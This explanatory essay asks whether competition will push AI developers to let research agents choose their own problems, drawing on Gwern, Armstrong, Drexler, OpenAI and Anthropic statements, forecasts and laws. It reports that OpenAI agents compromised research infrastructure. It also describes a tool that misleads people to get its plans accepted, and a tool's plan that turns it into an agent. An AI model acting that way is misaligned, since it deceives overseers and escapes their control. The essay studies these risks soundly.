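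The work began with one prompt, which asked Claude to look for noteworthy new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a report from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, about 950 agents then worked in parallel for 21 hours. They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20. While looking at the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the case to people for review.

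Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work and confirmed that the virus copies the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. Bassi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that nobody yet knows what the system does, so it may or may not prove useful.

People picked the family of enzymes as a test case and asked for something noteworthy. Claude decided what was noteworthy, and in doing so asked what these repeats are for, a narrower question that wasn't in the prompt. People then decided this was worth an experiment. The human choice was broad enough to leave the AI a real part in setting the problem, and it caused almost no delay, since one prompt started up to 20,000 hours of work by agents.

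It is less clear whether a person would have asked about the repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that the usual software for searching such databases sorts enzymes by features that people specify in advance, so it misses other oddities. A human expert who looked at the sequence could notice them, but the databases hold billions of sequences and double in size every four years. On this account, people could have thought of the question but lacked the time to look. They may even have had the time, since a biologist in Copenhagen says that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

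If people keep choosing the problems, they would lose few of the questions they only lack the time to find. An AI can read far more than people can and report what looks strange, and a person can choose from the report. The greater loss would be a question that people reject because they can't see its point even when an AI shows it to them. CRISPR shows how that could happen. Biologists first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in the DNA of certain bacteria, long before anyone could have known that it would lead to new medicines. A committee that ranked questions by their likely benefit to patients would have had little reason to fund research on it. But people did choose to pursue it, so the example counts against narrow standards of approval more than against human choice.

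So far there is little sign that AI would ask such questions if people let it. The agents in Fujimura's study, which could choose almost any topic, kept returning to the same satellite data, and the models in TasteVal recombined and adapted known methods. Anthropic's researchers could follow the most surprising method their alignment agents found, which is mildly encouraging for human control because it suggests that people can recognise some ideas they couldn't have produced. A good method is easier to recognise than a good question, though, because a method gets a score within hours.

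A laboratory could find out what it was missing by setting aside a small part of its budget, say 5%, for questions that an AI picks and people judge to be safe but pointless. People could still veto anything dangerous, and if the other questions did turn out to be pointless, the laboratory would lose only the money it had set aside. It would need patience, because a question like the one about CRISPR's repeats could look pointless for years.

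## Whether competition will lead developers to drop human problem-setting

A laboratory that has people choose its research problems accepts some delay, which a rival that lets an AI choose may avoid. People were arguing about this kind of pressure long before research agents existed. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* recounts that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that advanced AI would by default be a tool. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who can ignore it. The best-known reply is that agents will outcompete such tools.

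### Why tools might turn into agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern claims in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents both act and learn better than tools.

The first claim is mainly about speed and rests on Amdahl's law, which implies that the better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person it has to wait for. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked between moves that the programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Picking between suggested moves resembles approving an AI's experiments. Preparing openings, the role people kept longest, is the nearest thing in chess to setting the problem.

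The second claim is that an AI learns more from data it has chosen. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a reaction starts, to within one degree in a range of 1,000, and each experiment shows only whether the reaction happened. Testing temperatures at random takes on the order of 1,000 experiments. A program that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs ten, because 2^10 is 1,024. If ε is the acceptable error as a fraction of the range, the number of experiments falls from roughly 1/ε to log₂(1/ε). The gains are smaller in most real problems, but they can still be large. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning from human games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

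Gwern also argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. This argument assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and it leaves out how much harder an agent is to check than a tool.

In the chemist's example, too, the program chose the experiments but the chemist chose the reaction, and the program would be no more efficient if it had chosen the reaction itself. A person could even approve each of the ten temperatures, which would add only ten short delays. The second claim therefore gives developers a strong reason to let an AI choose its experiments and a much weaker one to let it choose the problem. Drivers still want to choose their destination even though, as Gwern points out, they really want to be there, not to get good directions from Google Maps.

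Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI could become an agent through its own advice. Suppose people ask a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan, which might just have people consult the tool so often, and follow it so closely, that it directs the work anyway.

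One commenter objected that a tool told to do something limited and then stop would not create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool but not the plan. Another wanted a definition of when a tool becomes an agent before anyone speculated about how it might fail. That is reasonable, because the argument applies only to tools that search through plans of every kind. A system that can only rank laboratory tests cannot propose that it be made into an agent. A third commenter asked how to stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small step seems sensible at the time. This is closer to what has happened since. Without needing a model to suggest it, engineers put language models into loops and gave them tools because the results were useful.

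### Research as a set of bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that getting the benefits of AI doesn't require an open-ended agent. Curing cancer, for example, involves many tasks, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling cells, comparing proposals and dividing up money. Separate AI systems could do each of these with a limited goal, and other systems could build new ones. A single agent that did everything would need all the same functions, but it would be opaque and harder to test. Drexler argues that companies and armies compete for results, which they can get without such an agent.

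Drexler also separates three roles for people that arguments about speed tend to combine:

- participation, which means doing some of the work inside the research loop
- guidance, which means setting objectives and assessing results
- monitoring, which means watching for danger and intervening

Of the three forms of human involvement, only participation necessarily slows the research loop, so a developer could drop it and keep the other two. But when each answer determines the next question, the person giving guidance has to do so during the loop, which slows it down as well.

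He expects AI to take over tactical decisions such as guiding missiles or trading shares, where being faster is an advantage. Strategic decisions leave more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Setting a research agenda is clearly strategic for a drug company that plans ten years ahead, but less clearly so in AI research, where an agent may finish a month's work in a day and need a new problem the next morning.

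Drexler also has a partial answer to Armstrong. Suppose a tool can recommend plan A, worth 10 if people follow it, or plan B, worth 8. People would accept A half the time and B nine times in ten, and a rejected plan is worth nothing. A tool designed to produce results recommends B, because B's expected value is 7.2 (0.9 × 8) and A's is 5 (0.5 × 10). It would also score higher by making either plan sound more attractive than it is. A tool designed to find the plan with the highest value if accepted recommends A, and it has no incentive to mislead people because persuasion adds nothing to its score. But it would still openly recommend the plan Armstrong worries about, turning the AI into an agent, if that plan had the highest value when accepted. Drexler warns that competition may favour persuasive advisers anyway.

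He also concedes that the same services would make open-ended agents easier to build, and he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others actively prevent it. He argues only that competition doesn't force anyone to build one. In a later essay on "open agencies", he again proposes combining human guidance with AI systems that make plans and carry them out.

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares intelligence with physical strength. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, and the forklift needs no aims of its own. Barak argues that language models are similar, because the vast majority of the computing power used to build them goes into predicting the next piece of text. He sees agents as one use of this intelligence, not its source, since people can make them from such a model with a prompt or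 some further training, and many agents with different aims can share one model.

This weakens the claim that an AI must be an agent to be intelligent, but it gives little reason to expect that humans will keep setting the problems. If a prompt is enough to make an agent, then agents are easy to make. Developers have also put far more computing power into reinforcement learning since 2023, so prediction accounts for a smaller share of what their best models can do. Barak himself concludes instead that a world of many competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent, and he doesn't promise that it would be safer.

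The research systems of 2026 partly support both sides. Co-Scientist's specialised agents resemble Drexler's services, but they all run on one general model. Anthropic's alignment agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, which supports Gwern's view. In nearly all these systems, the AI now chooses the experiments, while people still supply the question or at least the area. Researchers ran the exceptions, such as Fujimura's agents, to study what happens when people stop setting the problem, and competition did not force them to do so.

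Bengio and colleagues hope that legislation and treaties can counter the commercial demand for agents, though LawZero now plans to build its own. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It argues that companies build agents because users and investors want them, and that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave like an agent even if its engineers don't intend it.

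### What OpenAI and Anthropic plan

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the first goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

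According to the same report, by mid-August agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. Yet high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

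The company also says it wants to keep things that way. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) call entirely automating everything unfulfilling and dangerous, and write that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist, so this is the closest any developer has come to officially promising human problem-setting. But there is no mechanism to enforce this, and they add that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape".

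Pachocki's other statements suggest how little the promise might require of people. In March 2026 he described his aim as a "whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). People could set the direction of such a laboratory once a year and still be deciding what is worth doing. In September, his essay *An Alien Mind* predicted that AI systems would increasingly drive their own development if work continued on its current path. He called for interventions beyond what OpenAI could do alone, and he hopes for a slowdown, according to Kahn (2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

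Anthropic has been less specific about dates. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a blogger's summary, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's software, but that research taste remained among the hardest things for AI. Anthropic outlines three futures. In the one it considers most likely, AI keeps speeding up the engineering and people stay in control of research on new models, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

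Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, seems to expect something else. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), written a month earlier, he put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The two forecasts can both be right, because Clark's is about a system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor, and people might have such a system and still direct it. In that case the company would no longer need humans to set problems, and could choose to stop having them do so at any time.

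### How soon the choice might matter

People will keep setting problems for as long as AI is bad at it, whatever anyone promises. Two reports from November 2026 suggest that AI may not stay bad at it for long in AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation group METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach 160 hours, a working month, in a little over nine months.

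The 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers that METR chose, so it is little evidence about choosing problems. OpenAI's figure for interventions covers slightly older models, but it is a useful corrective because it comes from real research, where people still stepped in on much shorter tasks.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. This prediction covers problem-setting, at least by implication, because the best researchers owe much of their value to picking the right problems. If it is right, the argument that people choose problems better than AI will fail in AI research within about a year, leaving only the argument from safety. But the forecast relies mainly on an estimate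 of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research, and a speedup in coding and experiments need not carry over to judgment about what to study.

### What could keep people in the role

The pressure on developers to let AI choose research problems depends on how much they lose by waiting for people to choose. They lose little when each human choice starts many projects, so a developer that learns to set problems in batches has much less reason to hand the choice to AI.

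Outside AI research, customers are probably the strongest protection for human problem-setting. A drug company pays for work on the diseases it wants to treat, and an AI that chose to study something else would lose the contract, however good its research was. But some customers don't mind what the AI works on. An investor who only wants the highest return could leave every other choice to the system. Gwern observes that people who ask for stock tips would really like "a money pump". AI companies' own research is similar, because the goal "make the next model better" leaves almost everything open and no outside customer has asked a narrower question.

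Liability would help if it made a company pay for the harm that an unsupervised research programme caused. Suppose a company earns an extra $500 million a year by no longer having people choose its research problems, but this adds a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so a company that had to pay for all of it would keep people in charge. But if the company is worth only $20 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is $200 million a year and dropping human choice is profitable. Liability therefore works better for moderate, traceable harms than for the disasters that most worry people like Bengio. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, if an insurer could put a price on the risk.

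Safety frameworks, in which companies commit to precautions as their models become more capable, have had some effect. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it tightened security for its Astra models because of their possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class work in the affected kind of training fell by 59.2%. But the computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total fell by only about 2%.

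OpenAI concludes that new controls on computing power will shift it to other uses. Similarly, if a rule requiring humans to set research problems covered only the most capable models, a company could let slightly weaker ones choose their own research.

These commitments are also voluntary. Pachocki wants them to become legal requirements that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce, according to AInauten's *An Alien Mind*, a summary of his essay. Import AI reports that about 1,337 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Their request suggests that they don't trust their companies to do this alone.

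### Whether any law requires it

None of the main AI laws requires that people set an AI's research agenda. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the American laws, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the European dates.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties that bear on human control |
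|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | Design systems so that people can oversee them in use and override them |

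California's law comes closest in one respect, because a company's framework has to cover catastrophic risks from using its models internally, which is where automated AI research happens, but the company still decides what precautions to take. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight is stronger, but it applies to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

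Older rules are a stronger check in some fields, because ethics review and drug trial approval apply no matter who or what proposed the study. Drexler points out that such oversight is part of the task in medicine, so competition can't easily remove it. These rules let people refuse a study, but they don't stop an AI from choosing which studies to propose. Mathematics and AI research seldom involve patients or animals, so they have no comparable rules.

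Britain has made the clearest political proposal. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, reports that Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. International principles are to come before any British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the proposal is not yet binding.

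An agreement of this kind would have to define human direction, and a loose definition would be easy to satisfy. A company could have a director write "find ways to improve our models" once a year and truthfully report that a person had set the agenda. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell who had chosen a question, since a person can sign a proposal in seconds. They could more easily check whether a named person had approved each experiment above a certain amount of computing power, because large experiments leave records in the data centre. Pistillo and colleagues call this power of approval authorization. Under such a rule, an AI could still choose the questions, but it could not run a large experiment on any of them until a person had agreed that the question was worth the money.
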